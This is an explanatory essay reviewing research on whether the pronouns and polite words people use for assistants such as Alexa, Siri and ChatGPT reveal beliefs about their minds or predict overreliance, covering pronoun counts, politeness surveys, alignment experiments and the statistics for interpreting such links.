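# Whether the words users choose for an assistant predict how much they rely on it

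## The question and the terms it needs

Voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa and Apple's Siri answer spoken requests. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT answer typed requests and, increasingly, spoken ones. People refer to these systems in different ways. After asking the same assistant when the last train leaves, one person might tell a friend "she told me 11:40", while another might say "it says 11:40". Abercrombie, Cercas Curry and colleagues collected online reviews and forum posts about assistants for *Alexa, Google, Siri* (2021). In these, one Alexa owner insists on "her" because "she is more than just a device", while a Siri user recalls that "it listened, did what it was told for the most part".

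Inferring overreliance from Maria's use of "she" for the assistant takes several steps, and each could fail. She would have to believe the assistant has something like a mind, trust it because of that belief, follow its advice because she trusts it, and miss its mistakes as a result. If all of that held, the pronoun would be an easily observed warning sign, and designers might have a reason to discourage it. But Maria may only be matching her pronoun to a female voice. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* allows that some talk like hers is harmless fun or roleplay, while arguing that a significant number of users may mean it.

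### Words, beliefs, trust and behavior

Personifying language is wording that treats a system as a person, such as "she", a given name, "thank you" or "my friend". Researchers differ on what counts. Abercrombie and colleagues counted pronouns, which are easy to tally, but this method classifies the Siri user's language as impersonal even though that user wrote that Siri "listened". Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, used a much broader definition for messages people had sent to ChatGPT, counting "you", "please", slang and greetings. Second-person pronouns appear in about 72 percent of the messages they flagged, but someone who types "can you fix this formula" is arguably just using ordinary English. Rates of personifying language from different studies are therefore hard to compare unless the studies used the same markers.

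Human-like cues are features of the system that resemble a person, such as a voice, a name, a warm tone or the word "I". Abercrombie and colleagues call the user's contribution personification and the designer's anthropomorphism, but many researchers use "anthropomorphism" for both. Not every cue is deliberate. *Designing Around Stigma* (2026) describes a menstrual-health chatbot that used feminine forms for itself because it wrote in Roman Urdu, a gendered language, although its developers had given it no gender.

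Mind attribution is a person's belief that a system can think or feel. Psychologists distinguish two dimensions of it, intelligence (capacities such as memory, reasoning and planning) and experience (states such as pleasure, fear and guilt). In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) had people rate ChatGPT on ten capacities of each sort. A person can credit a chatbot with an excellent memory and no feelings, and calling it "she" doesn't show which dimension the speaker has in mind.

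Stated trust is how far people say they trust a system, usually on a rating scale. Reliance is what they do, such as accepting its answer, following its advice or handing it a decision. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that the two can differ, since a person may distrust a system and still have to use it. For example, an employer may require a clerk to use a particular program. Overreliance means accepting a wrong answer, and underreliance means rejecting a right one.

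Authority projection means that a user treats an assistant as a superior whose judgment outranks their own. It does not require personifying language, since people defer to pocket calculators too. Much personifying language also treats the assistant as an inferior, as when a user addresses it as a servant.

### Why more reliance can be better

The table gives invented figures for three users who each ask an assistant the same 100 questions. The assistant gets 80 right and 20 wrong. A decision is sound if the user accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one.

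| User | Right answers accepted | Right answers rejected (underreliance) | Wrong answers accepted (overreliance) | Wrong answers rejected | Total accepted | Sound decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | 76 | 4 | 14 | 6 | 90 | 82 |
| Tom | 48 | 32 | 4 | 16 | 52 | 64 |
| Lena | 76 | 4 | 2 | 18 | 78 | 94 |

Maria relies on the assistant far more than Tom does, and she accepts more of its wrong answers, 14 to his 4. But Tom also rejects 32 good answers, so he makes twice as many poor decisions as Maria. Lena accepts 26 more answers than Tom but fewer wrong ones, because she can tell good answers from bad.

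Whether Maria or Tom does better depends on the assistant. If it got only 40 questions right, and Maria and Tom accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, Maria would make 56 sound decisions and Tom 72. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) found a similar reversal in an experiment, where trust in chatbots was associated with better answers when the chatbot was right and worse ones when it was wrong. The stakes also matter, because accepting one wrong drug dose could outweigh ignoring all the correct train times that Tom ignored.

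If people who call the assistant "she" accept more of its answers, researchers still need to know which answers were right to tell whether those people use it badly.

Researchers also have to know what the person would have done alone. Someone who already believed that the last train leaves at 11:40 isn't relying on the assistant when they agree with it. Studies usually deal with this by having people answer first, then showing them the advice and letting them revise. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 worked this way. The informative cases are those where the first answer and the advice disagree, because they show whether people correct a wrong answer when the advice is good and keep a right one when the advice is bad.

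*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two common scores for such revisions. Switch fraction is how often people change their first answer to the one advised. Weight of advice measures how far people move their numerical estimates toward the advice. If a person guesses 40 million for a country's population, sees advice of 60 million and settles on 50 million, the weight is 0.5. Neither score distinguishes good changes from bad ones, so a high value on either may reflect good judgment or too much trust in the advice.

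### How researchers put a number on a link

A correlation, written *r*, measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together. It runs from −1 (one always falls as the other rises) through 0 (no straight-line pattern) to 1.

Squaring *r* gives the variance explained, which is the share of the differences between people on one measure that goes along with their differences on the other. Yazan and colleagues report a correlation of 0.334 between how often people use chatbots and how far they trust them. The square is about 0.11, so frequency of use accounts for about 11 percent of the variation in trust. Despite the word "explained," the calculation doesn't show why two measures are related. For example, *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* cites a correlation of 0.79 between countries' chocolate consumption and their number of Nobel laureates, which means that chocolate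 consumption "explains" 62 percent of the variance in laureates.

The Bayes factor answers a different need. An ordinary significance test can fail to find an effect either because there is none or because the study was too small, and the result looks the same in both cases. A Bayes factor compares two hypotheses directly:

Bayes factor for "no effect" = probability of the data if there is no effect ÷ probability of the data if there is one

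A Bayes factor of 10 means that the data are ten times as probable under "no effect", 0.1 means the reverse, and a value near 1 means that the data barely favor either side. By convention, 3 counts as substantial evidence and 10 as strong. (Some papers invert the ratio, which turns 10 into 0.1.) *Replication of null results* (Pawel, Heyard and colleagues, 2024) shows what this adds with two pairs of cancer-biology experiments, none of which had found a significant effect. In one pair, the Bayes factors for "no effect" were 5 and 4.1, which is substantial evidence that there was none. In the other, they were slightly below 1, so those experiments provided almost no evidence either way. The method's weakness is that researchers must first specify how large an effect they expect, and different expectations yield different factors from the same data.

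### Four explanations for a link

A survey might find that people who call their assistant "she" also follow its advice more often. This could happen in at least four ways.

Perhaps the word expresses a belief, and the belief causes the reliance. Maria thinks the assistant understands her questions, so she calls it "she" and accepts its answers. If a teacher trained her to say "it", she would still accept them. This account requires the belief to encourage reliance, which it may not do. Colombatto and colleagues found that attributing intelligence to an assistant and attributing experience to it relate to advice-taking in opposite directions. The word also has to reflect what the user believes. *The Embodied Hijack* cites a systematic review in which users ascribed beliefs and goals to systems that they acknowledged had none.

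Or the words themselves may change what people believe. Someone who often hears an assistant called "she", or who calls it that out of habit, may come to picture a mind behind the answers and then rely on it. Only this explanation, of the four, implies that correcting the word would by itself reduce reliance.

The natural test is a framing experiment, in which researchers change only how they name or describe a system, randomly assign participants to read one of the descriptions, and compare the responses. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reports one and notes that few such controlled experiments exist. However, participants in a framing experiment read words that an experimenter chose, whereas the question about Maria concerns words that she chose. A closer test would have half the participants write about an assistant as "she" and the other half as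 "it", and then offer everyone the same advice.

A one-time survey cannot separate these two explanations, even if it measures belief well, because both can produce the same numbers. Under both, the link between word and reliance should shrink or vanish once an analyst compares only people who hold the same belief. If the belief produces both the word and the reliance, it is a confounder, a shared cause that creates a misleading link. If the word produces the belief and the belief produces the reliance, it is a mediator, a step on the causal path. Baumeister, Kocher and colleagues explain in *Cross-Sectional Studies* (2026) that researchers must measure a mediator after the supposed cause and before the outcome, which is seldom possible with a single questionnaire.

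The product's design could also cause both the words and the reliance. A company might give its speaker a woman's name and voice, so customers say "she". The same speaker might read out one answer with no links to check, so customers accept it. Neither habit would cause the other. Experiments on design make this explanation plausible. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, varied how chatbots behaved and found that warmth predicted both how human-like people judged a chatbot and how far they trusted it. If design fully explains the link, the link should appear when researchers pool users of different products and disappear among users of one product. Maria and Tom use the same assistant, which rules out most of this explanation in their case, but not all of it, since Maria may speak to the assistant while Tom types.

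Finally, something about the user, such as frequent use or loneliness, may affect both word choice and reliance. A person who consults an assistant ten times a day may start calling it "she" and may also stop checking its answers. *Qualitative Approximations to Causality* (Höfler, Trautmann and Kanske, 2021) gives a simple rule for the size of the resulting bias. With one shared cause and straight-line relationships, the bias equals the effect of that cause on the first variable multiplied by its effect on the second. If frequent use raised the tendency to say "she" by 0.4 on a standardized scale and reliance by 0.5, it would create a link of 0.2 between them even if they had no other connection.

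Because the two effects multiply, a factor that barely affects either the word or the reliance can add little bias, however strongly it affects the other. If the two effects have opposite signs, the factor will mask a real positive link. For example, heavy users might drop the pleasantries and yet rely on the assistant more. Researchers can ask people about their habits and compare those with similar answers, but this only accounts for the factors they asked about. Random assignment also accounts for the others, because it doesn't depend on loneliness or any other trait of the user.

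Reliance could also influence the words people choose. A person who has followed a chatbot's advice every evening for a year may start to call it a friend. Only an experiment or records of the same people over time can show which came first.

### Predicting without causing

Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, distinguishes explaining from predicting, which researchers often conflate. Explaining here means testing whether one thing causes another. Predicting means estimating new observations from known ones, which requires only an association. A user's choice of "she" could therefore help identify people who will follow an assistant's advice under any of the four explanations. *Common mistakes in biostatistics* gives the similar example of smoking, which is associated with drinking but does not cause alcoholism. A doctor who learns that a patient smokes has some reason to ask about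 alcohol, but getting the patient to quit smoking would be a poor way to treat the drinking.

A prediction with no cause behind it is also fragile. If the link between "she" and reliance came entirely from a female default voice, it could vanish when the company changed the default. In a paper, "predicts" often means only that two measures correlated among the people studied. Shmueli reports that a search of 1,072 articles in two leading information-systems journals found 52 empirical papers with predictive claims, of which seven included proper predictive modeling or testing.

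*Improving the teaching of "correlation does not equal causation" in Introductory Psychology* suggests that students may overcorrect and hear the familiar slogan as "correlation means no causation". A correlation between calling an assistant "she" and following its advice would not rule out that the word affects whether users follow the advice.

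## What calling an assistant "she" says about what a person believes

Maria's use of "she" is supposed to indicate that she thinks the assistant has a mind, and that belief is supposed to lead her to rely on it too much. The first step fails if people who say "she" are no more likely than others to think the assistant has a mind.

### Habit or belief

In the early 1990s Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford University had a desktop computer teach students some facts, test them, and then praise its own teaching. Some students rated the computer on the same machine, and others on an identical one in another room. People usually speak more kindly of someone when that person is the one asking, and the students did the same for the computer. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) reports average ratings of 5.6 on the same machine and 4.5 on the other. CASA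 stands for "Computers Are Social Actors", the theory that grew out of such experiments.

Nass and Moon (2000) reviewed this research in *Machines and Mindlessness* and concluded that people apply social rules to computers mindlessly. On their account, politeness is overlearned, meaning people have practiced it so often that a familiar cue triggers it without thought. The students in the politeness experiment used computers every day, and people in these studies typically denied treating a machine socially. Nass and Moon therefore held that anthropomorphism, meaning a sincere belief that the machine is like a person, "cannot explain the results". If they are right, Maria's "thank you" is evidence about her upbringing but hardly any about her view of the assistant.

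The rival view is that social talk follows from what people believe about their conversation partner. Its best support comes from experiments that keep the partner the same and change only what people think it is. Shechtman and Horowitz had participants type messages to a computer that gave scripted replies. They told some participants that they were talking to a program and others that it was a person next door. Those who thought they were talking to a person did far more to build a relationship. Aharoni and Fridlund (2007) also saw more social behavior toward an interviewer they had labeled as human. In *One size fits all?*, which adapted a test of everyday considerateness for robots, people treated robots less considerately than they treat humans.

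So belief affects how people talk. But talking socially to a machine doesn't show that a person holds the belief, because many nonbelievers may talk that way too.

The habit view has also lost some of its original support. Heyselaar repeated the politeness experiment with 132 people, following the published scripts, and the average rating was 5.7 on both machines. This counts against the explanation that human brains evolved when only living things behaved socially and so cannot help responding to a machine that does, because brains have not evolved much since 1994. The result is less of a problem for the version based on learned habit, since a habit could have faded as people got used to computers. Heyselaar also concedes that participants may have assumed the two computers were connected and been polite on both. And the machine in the experiment had no voice and called itself "this computer",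 so the result may not apply to Alexa or ChatGPT.

The dispute is partly about what counts as a belief. *Anthropomorphism of computers* questions whether anthropomorphism has to be a conscious conviction or can also be mindless. Someone might picture a mind behind the voice while talking to an assistant without ever forming the opinion that there is one. On a questionnaire, that person would honestly deny thinking so. Attempts to separate the two kinds of anthropomorphism have had mixed results, according to the University of Florida's *The Psychological Mechanisms Behind Users' Social Response to Emerging Technologies*.

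### Seven older adults and a smart speaker

Pradhan, Findlater and Lazar (2019), in *"Phantom Friend" or "Just a Box with Information"*, studied how people formed their views of an assistant from the first day. They put Amazon Echo Dots, small speakers that run Alexa, in the homes of seven people aged 65 to 83 for three weeks. None had used a voice assistant before, and six lived alone. The researchers interviewed each person four times, collected a short daily diary entry by automated phone call, and logged the commands.

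All seven people called Alexa "she" or "her" at some point, but the pronoun didn't reliably show what they meant. One woman said "her" to a visitor because the name "Alexa" would have woken the device. A man said that "she worked fine" after a fault, as he might have said of a car. The woman who avoided the name also used "it" while describing how Alexa made her laugh in the mornings.

Their views of the device also varied. The same woman called Alexa a "phantom friend" and said she knew it wasn't a real person. Another participant said it sometimes seemed like a person, though she knew it was not. A third put it in neither category: "I think of it as that's Alexa".

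Pradhan and colleagues identified some of what led participants to describe Alexa as company or as a device. Participants tended to describe it as company when it answered promptly, returned a "good morning" or used their name. They also tended to do so when they were in the same room as Alexa or felt lonely, often in a specific way. One widowed or formerly married woman had friends to say goodnight to in the lobby of her building, but nobody to say it to her once she was in her pajamas, and she liked hearing it from Alexa. Participants described Alexa as a device when it sat silent, failed to respond or was in another room. Two also did so because of its "chat" feature, which was meant to be sociable but kept asking questions without following up on the answers. One woman supposed that it "probably says the same thing to everybody".

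Participants' attitudes toward the assistant did not change in a consistent direction over time. Two participants first described it as company or a companion and later as a program or "a good object to have". Two others felt odd or silly talking to a machine at first, but by the end one called it "an invisible friend" and the other was exchanging greetings with it.

The study shows that one person can say "she" whether or not they are thinking of Alexa as a companion, sometimes within a few minutes. A researcher who heard only one sentence could easily put that person in the wrong group. The study had only seven participants, so it can't show how common this is, and the daily phone calls may have prompted them to use Alexa more than they otherwise would have.

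### Casual descriptions and considered answers

An experiment on robots tested a similar gap under more controlled conditions. Participants saw a photo of a robot or human interviewer and read transcripts of a health interview in which the interviewer was polite or impolite. They summarized the interview in their own words and marked adjectives about the interviewer as true or false. Later they answered a survey on whether a robot interviewer would have moods, attitudes and feelings.

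People described the robot in strongly human terms in the summaries and the adjective task, but they attributed very little to robots in the survey. One explanation is that the casual wording didn't reflect a belief, since "rude" is the most convenient English word for an interviewer that says rude things. Another is that people respond to a particular robot in a particular scene as if it had a mind, then reason their way out of it when someone asks about robots in general. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

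Participants who had read about the robot interviewer, rather than the human one, tended to attribute more to robots in the survey as well. This makes it harder to treat the survey answers as people's fixed, real opinions, because considered beliefs may shift toward the casual descriptions with exposure.

### Other sources of a pronoun

In many languages the pronoun depends on the noun's grammatical gender. A German speaker can refer to the same system as *die KI* (the AI), *der Chatbot* or *das Programm*, and the matching pronouns are *sie* ("she"), *er* ("he") and *es* ("it"). French has no neuter pronoun. In these languages a pronoun is informative mainly when it departs from the noun's gender. Germans often use *sie* for *das Mädchen* (the girl), a neuter noun, because girls are female. Someone who begins with *der Chatbot* and continues with *sie* has likewise made a choice. In English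 the default for a machine is "it", so there is always some reason for "she", but it need not be a belief that the machine thinks, since sailors have long called ships "she" without believing that ships think.

The product's name is often enough to explain why a person calls an assistant "she". Alexa is a woman's name, and English speakers match the pronoun to the name, as they do with characters in novels. A reader can call Sherlock Holmes "he" without believing that he is real. Counts of pronouns, such as those by Abercrombie and colleagues, cannot show whether a speaker is following the name or expressing a belief about the assistant.

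People also copy each other's words. A child whose parents say "ask her" will probably say "her" long before having any view about what the assistant is. Two earlier studies that Pradhan and colleagues discuss found more personifying language in households with several people. Imitation could explain this, but larger households also have more occasion to talk about the device.

Some people who call an assistant "she" are joking. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* distinguishes ironic attributions of mind, like those people make to characters in a film, from unironic ones, which the speaker would stand by if asked. "Siri is in a mood today" is usually ironic. The distinction isn't always clear, because some users of companion chatbots may not know how seriously they mean what they say.

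### Why people say "please" and "thank you"

Most people say they are polite to AI, and most do not think it has feelings. Ipsos' *Nearly one in five give Britons turn to AI for personal advice* reports a July 2025 poll of 2,189 British adults. Of those who used AI tools, 67 percent said they were always or sometimes polite to them. Of all the adults, 64 percent disagreed that AI can feel emotion. If both figures held for the same group, at least 31 percent of it would both say they are polite to AI and disagree that it can feel emotion, because the two shares add up to 131 percent.

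People who are polite to an assistant seldom give its feelings as the reason. In a survey of about 1,000 people reported in TechRadar's *Are you polite to ChatGPT?*, 82 percent of polite American users said that it was nice to say "please" and "thank you", and the other 18 percent were hedging against an AI uprising. Those shares add up to 100 percent, so respondents may have had only two answers to choose from. Zhu and Chu (2025), in *To thank AI, or not to thank, that is the question*, avoided this problem by analyzing 287 answers that people had written on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. About 64 percent favored thanking AI and 21 percent opposed it. The most common reason among supporters was practical: thanks might bring better results or teach AI good values. Thanking it in case it ever became sentient was a close second. Others cited habit or good character, and some regarded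 the AI as a friend, a pen pal or a lover.

Habit is a good explanation for the way many of these people talk. One participant in the smart speaker study thanked Alexa for reading out her grocery list and explained that her mother had raised her to say thank you. A ChatGPT user quoted in Scientific American's *Please Be Polite to ChatGPT* wrote that "it's how I would talk to a real person who was helping me", which implies that ChatGPT isn't one. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (2026) points out that politeness protects the other party's "face", or social standing, and that a chatbot has none to protect. Yet one user in its examples praises a chatbot's work, including the length, before asking for a change, as a tactful manager would.

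But if politeness were purely a reflex, it should appear from the first message. The woman whose mother had taught her to say "thank you" felt silly talking to Alexa at first, and settled into greetings and thanks over the three weeks. *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* (2024) found something similar in chatbot logs. "Please" became much more common after the opening message and then declined, whereas people talking to each other usually put it in the first request. The paper suggests that users start out as if typing into a search engine and then slip into conversation. That would be a change in how they picture the system, though not quite a belief about its mind. But the later counts leave out people who stopped after one message. Those people may be less polite, which would explain part of the rise even if nobody changed how they wrote.

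*Mind your manners* (Lazebnik, Zalmanson and Mokryn, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,684 participants. According to *No Universal Courtesy* (2026), their politeness toward AI declined over a session.

Some evidence connects politeness to beliefs about the assistant. *No Universal Courtesy* describes an experiment in which 25 people used ChatGPT by voice and by text. Speaking made them more polite and more inclined to see the system as conscious. *What Makes People Say Thanks to AI* (2024) reports that people are more polite to more intelligent systems. Neither result shows that the belief produced the politeness. Speaking could have caused each effect separately, and people could be more polite to a more intelligent system because it helps them more.

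Comparisons between countries, however, suggest that politeness to AI doesn't track belief that it could be conscious. Khaleej Times' *'Please, ChatGPT'* reports a YouGov survey in which 55.5 percent of people in the United Arab Emirates said they were always or often polite to AI, compared with 31.1 percent in Denmark. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* cites a separate survey across seventy countries in which Arabic speakers were much more skeptical than others that machines could be conscious. The comparison is loose because most residents of the Emirates are foreigners and many don't speak Arabic.

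People's reports of their own manners may not match what they type. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) sorted 250,000 conversations by the user's tone and classed 81.5 percent as blunt, 5.6 percent as polite and 0.4 percent as deferential (apologizing or hedging so heavily that users lower their own authority). Survey respondents may not be exaggerating, because a person who is polite in one conversation out of twenty can truthfully tick "sometimes", and heavy users, who supply most conversations, may be the bluntest. But a researcher who used "please" to identify believers would get very different numbers from a questionnaire and from a log.

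### Children's pronouns

More children than adults credit assistants with minds, so children's words might seem a better guide to what they believe. A University of Edinburgh survey of 166 children aged six to eleven found that about three in ten thought a smart speaker could think for itself, while four in ten weren't sure. In Duke University's *Roomba your pet and Alexa your friend*, the researcher Flanagan describes children who said that Alexa can think and has emotions, but that a Roomba, a robot vacuum, can't think and has no emotions. The older children in that research credited the machines with less thought and emotion.

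Even so, their pronouns don't sort neatly. The University of Edinburgh's *Alexa doesn't have that many feelings* (2023) includes children's answers to a question about what happens after someone switches Alexa off. Four of them fill every combination of pronoun and apparent belief:

| Pronoun | Suggests a mind or a life | Suggests neither |
|---|---|---|
| "She" | "she is dead" | "She recharges" |
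| "It" | "It probably goes to sleep because it can't be bothered with us humans" | "it does not have feelings or a brain" |

The child who wrote "it" gave Alexa a more definite personality than either child who wrote "she". "Dead" may not belong in its column, since people also call a phone battery dead. These are single answers, and "she" could still be more common among children who believe Alexa has a mind. To find out, researchers would have to record each child's pronouns and ask the same child about Alexa's thoughts and feelings, preferably after noting which pronoun the parents use.

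### Which words are better evidence

A word is good evidence of a belief if believers use it much more often than nonbelievers do. Suppose that 20 of 100 users think their assistant has feelings. If 18 of those 20 say "please", and so do 48 of the other 80, then 27 percent of the people who say it are believers, which is not much more than the 20 percent among all users. Now suppose that 6 of the 20 believers say in earnest that an insult would hurt the assistant, and 2 of the 80 nonbelievers say so without quite meaning it. Then 75 percent of the people who say it are believers. These invented figures show why a rare remark can be better evidence of a belief than a common one. The absence of the remark is weak evidence of disbelief, since 14 of the 20 believers never make it.

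"Please" and "thank you" are among the weakest signs that a user thinks of an assistant as a person, because people who don't think so have many other reasons to say them. "She" is only slightly better evidence when the product has a woman's name and voice, and in German, where pronouns follow grammatical gender, it may be no evidence at all. It would be stronger evidence if the user said it of a system with a neutral name that most people around them call "it". A name the user invented is probably stronger evidence than "Alexa", because the user chose it, although people also name things they don't think of as people, such as cars.

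"Friend" is harder to interpret. Three of the seven people with Echo Dots used the word, and one of them later told the researchers that Alexa was like a program. The word seems to be better evidence of what the assistant does for someone, such as breaking the silence in an empty flat, than of what that person thinks it is.

Statements about the assistant's inner life are stronger evidence of belief than the pronoun, especially when they explain or predict something. "She's quiet because I upset her" explains the silence only if the assistant can be upset. Verbs of knowing and thinking are weaker evidence than verbs of feeling, because people routinely say that a phone "thinks" it is in another city. They also point to intelligence rather than experience. Colombatto and colleagues found that these two kinds of attribution had opposite links to advice-taking, which a count that combines "she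 knows" with "she's sad" could hide.

Any of these statements is better evidence of belief if the speaker stands by it when questioned, and better still if the speaker acts on it at some personal risk. Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, said publicly in 2022 that the company's language model LaMDA was conscious, and sought legal representation for it. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* treats this as a fairly clear case of sincere belief, partly because people don't usually take such risks for a joke. Few users will ever do anything similar, so the practical test for most of them is to ask directly. That test is imperfect because, as the robot experiment suggests, a person who calmly denies that machines have feelings may still respond to one as if it had them.

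## How an assistant's design shapes the words users choose for it

Maria's assistant came with a name, a voice and a way of talking. If those features lead most of its users to call it "she", Maria's use of the word may reflect the product's design more than anything about her.

### Pronouns for Alexa, Google Assistant and Siri

In March 2021, Abercrombie and colleagues collected 39,123 English-language reviews and forum posts about three voice assistants. They used software to match each pronoun to what it referred to, then counted the pronouns matched to an assistant.

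| Assistant | Source | Reviews or posts | "She/her" | "He/him" | "It" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa | Amazon | 5,000 | 70.1% | 0% | 26.8% |
| Alexa | Google Play | 12,537 | 76.5% | 0.1% | 20.4% |
| Alexa | Reddit | 5,022 | 74.7% | 0.5% | 19.9% |
| Google Assistant | Google Play | 13,144 | 36.8% | 6.2% | 55.4% |
| Google Assistant | Reddit | 2,064 | 11.2% | 3.6% | 80.5% |
| Siri | Reddit | 1,356 | 81.2% | 6.1% | 10.7% |

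The remaining pronouns were "they" or "them" for a single assistant. The figures are shares of pronouns, not people, so a reviewer who writes "she" ten times counts ten times. Some of the percentages may also come from small samples, since those for the Google Assistant forum are consistent with as few as 169 pronouns and those for Siri with as few as 197.

People called Google Assistant "she" much less often than Alexa, even though Google Assistant had a female voice by default and Alexa had only a female voice. Abercrombie and colleagues think the name is the likely reason, since "Alexa" and "Siri" are women's names and "Google Assistant" is a company's name followed by a job. Comparing three products can't confirm this, because they differ in many other ways.

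The product also doesn't completely determine which pronoun people use. People wrote "she" for Google Assistant more than three times as often on Google Play as on Reddit. Purington and colleagues, whose work Abercrombie and colleagues discuss, read a small number of Alexa reviews by hand in 2017 and found that personal pronouns were about as common as "it".

### How the assistants answered questions about themselves

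Amazon, Apple and Google did not officially present their assistants as women. Amazon's branding guidelines deny that Alexa has a gender identity, although the same sentence says that "she has a persona". Apple told developers not to use words such as "she" or "him" for Siri, and Google advised them not to gender its Assistant.

In line with this policy, all three assistants denied having a gender when asked, and Siri compared itself to cacti and certain fish. They were less direct about whether they were human. Siri replied, "I'm not a person or a robot, I'm software, here to help." Google Assistant said only that it had heard it was personable, and Alexa said it liked to imagine itself as a bit like an aurora borealis.

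Users mostly called Alexa and Siri "she." Few would have read guidelines meant for developers or asked an assistant its gender, but they saw or heard its name whenever they used the product.

Abercrombie and colleagues also asked each assistant 100 personal questions, such as "Do you have kids?" Two annotators marked the replies that suggested feelings or uniquely human activities. They marked 47 percent of Google Assistant's replies, 22 percent of Alexa's and 12 percent of Siri's. Part of the gap arose because Google Assistant failed to answer only 8 of the questions, while Alexa failed to answer 43 and Siri 63. If none of those non-answers counted as human-like, the shares among the remaining replies were 51 percent for Google Assistant, 39 percent for Alexa and 32 percent for Siri.

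On either calculation, Siri gave the fewest human-like replies and had the highest share of "she", while Google Assistant gave the most and had the lowest share. This pattern counts against the idea that people use "she" for whichever assistant acts most like a person, and it fits the explanation based on names.

Users' choice of pronoun didn't match their warmth toward the assistant either. Siri ranked first of the three assistants in counts of "she", but a word-counting program gave the Reddit posts about it the lowest score for emotional tone, 42, compared with 55 for Google Assistant and 60 for Alexa. A researcher's ranking of users' attachment to the three would therefore depend on which measure the researcher used.

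### Why people adopt a partner's words

An assistant can also influence users' wording by example, because people in conversation tend to pick up each other's words and grammar, which psychologists call alignment. *Linguistic alignment between people and computers* (Branigan, Pickering and colleagues, 2010) describes an experiment in which researchers telephoned Dutch shopkeepers to ask when they closed. The shopkeepers tended to reply "At 5 o'clock" when asked "At what time does your shop close?" and "5 o'clock" when asked "What time does your shop close?"

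Part of the explanation is priming. Hearing a word keeps it active in memory, so the listener is more likely to use it next, whoever said it. Speakers also choose words they expect their partner to understand. A native English speaker may call a rocking chair "the chair that can go back and forth" after hearing a struggling foreign speaker do so. And people may copy each other to be polite or likable. Waitresses in one experiment received larger tips when they repeated customers' orders exactly than when they paraphrased them.

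If people copy words because of priming, they should copy a computer's words as much as a person's. If they copy words to be understood, they should copy a computer more than a person when they expect it to understand less. If they copy words to be liked, they have no reason to copy a computer more than a person, and may copy it less.

*The role of beliefs in lexical alignment* (Branigan, Pickering and colleagues, 2011) reports five experiments in which participants took turns with a partner, naming pictures and choosing the picture that matched the partner's description. The researchers told participants that the partner was either a person or a computer, but every partner followed a script. Participants repeated the partner's words more when they thought it was a computer, and more with a computer presented as less capable than with one presented as more capable.

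So users copy an assistant's wording at least some of the time to make themselves understood. A user who adopts its wording may be adjusting to the limits of a machine rather than treating it as a person.

Other experiments have not found this effect of belief. *Let's Talk about Dialogue* describes spoken tasks in which people matched the words and grammar of human and computer partners equally. They did so whether the computer's voice was robotic or more human-like, although people in a preliminary study had rated the robotic voice as a less competent partner. Priming would explain this pattern without any role for beliefs.

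The disagreement may depend partly on how much evidence people have of their partner's performance. In *Lexical alignment to non-native speakers*, Ivanova, Branigan and colleagues had native speakers of British English play a picture-matching game. The speakers copied the words of non-native partners more than those of native partners, but not when they had evidence of how well the partner was matching the pictures. If the same is true of machines, assumptions about what an assistant can understand should affect a new user's wording more than an experienced user's.

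The style of a computer's messages can also change how people write without measurably changing how intelligent they expect it to be. *Effects of message style on users' attributions toward agents* (1994) reports an experiment in which people typed airline reservations to a computer agent simulated by a hidden person. The agent's messages were telegraphic, fluent or anthropomorphic. Although the agent accepted any wording, people who took the initiative tended to model their typing on its messages. People also put more effort into the exchange when the messages were anthropomorphic. There was no evidence that messages in natural language led them to expect more intelligence than telegraphic ones did, though the experiment could have missed a small difference.

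Alignment explains some kinds of personifying language better than others. A chatbot that writes in courteous full sentences gives users a model for greetings, "please" and "thanks". This may partly explain why "please" became more common after the opening message in the chatbot logs described earlier. Alignment explains "she" less well, because an assistant speaking English calls itself "I" and seldom says which pronoun others should use for it.

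### A voice and the word "I"

*Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2024) tested two human-like cues in an experiment with 2,165 American adults. Each participant put 20 preset questions about medication, health, careers, travel and cooking to a mock chatbot. Every answer began "Here's what I found" for some participants and "Here's what the system found" for others. About half of each group only read the answers, while the rest also heard a synthetic female voice read them aloud. The answers were otherwise identical. The researchers recorded what people thought of the system but did not count the pronouns they used for it, so the experiment concerns beliefs and stated trust more than word choice.

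Participants rated how human-like the system seemed on five scales, such as machine-like to human-like, with a maximum total of 25. The voice raised the total by about 0.7 points, and "I" had no detectable effect. The voice's effect was small compared with the differences between people. In a later analysis of part of the same data, the lowest quarter of participants scored 15 or less and the highest quarter 21 or more.

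Participants also judged the information itself after each answer. Hearing the voice raised the odds of a higher accuracy rating by roughly a fifth. It did not detectably change how risky participants thought it would be to rely on the answer, whether they said they would check it elsewhere, or how trustworthy they rated the system overall.

The word "I" had no overall effect on any of these ratings. For medication, it was associated with higher accuracy and lower risk ratings, and the reverse was true for careers. Cohn and colleagues speculate that "I" made medication information sound as if it came from an expert but made career information seem subjective. Since the effects were small, went in opposite directions and appeared in only two of the five topics, they are weak evidence that "I" affects trust.

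All the accuracy results may be less certain than they look. The standard error, which measures how uncertain an estimate is, was about 0.004 for the voice's effect on accuracy ratings, but 0.03 for its effect on risk ratings and 0.04 for checking. The same people gave all three ratings, so it is hard to see why the accuracy estimate would be so much more precise.

People who rated the system as more human-like also rated it as more trustworthy. But the voice raised ratings of human-likeness without detectably raising ratings of trustworthiness, so the correlation doesn't show that making a system more human-like makes people trust it more. One of the five scales used to measure human-likeness ran from incompetent to competent, which also made some correlation with trust likely. In the experiment by Kadambi and colleagues, which varied how chatbots behaved, a chatbot's competence predicted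 how much people trusted it but didn't predict how human-like they found it.

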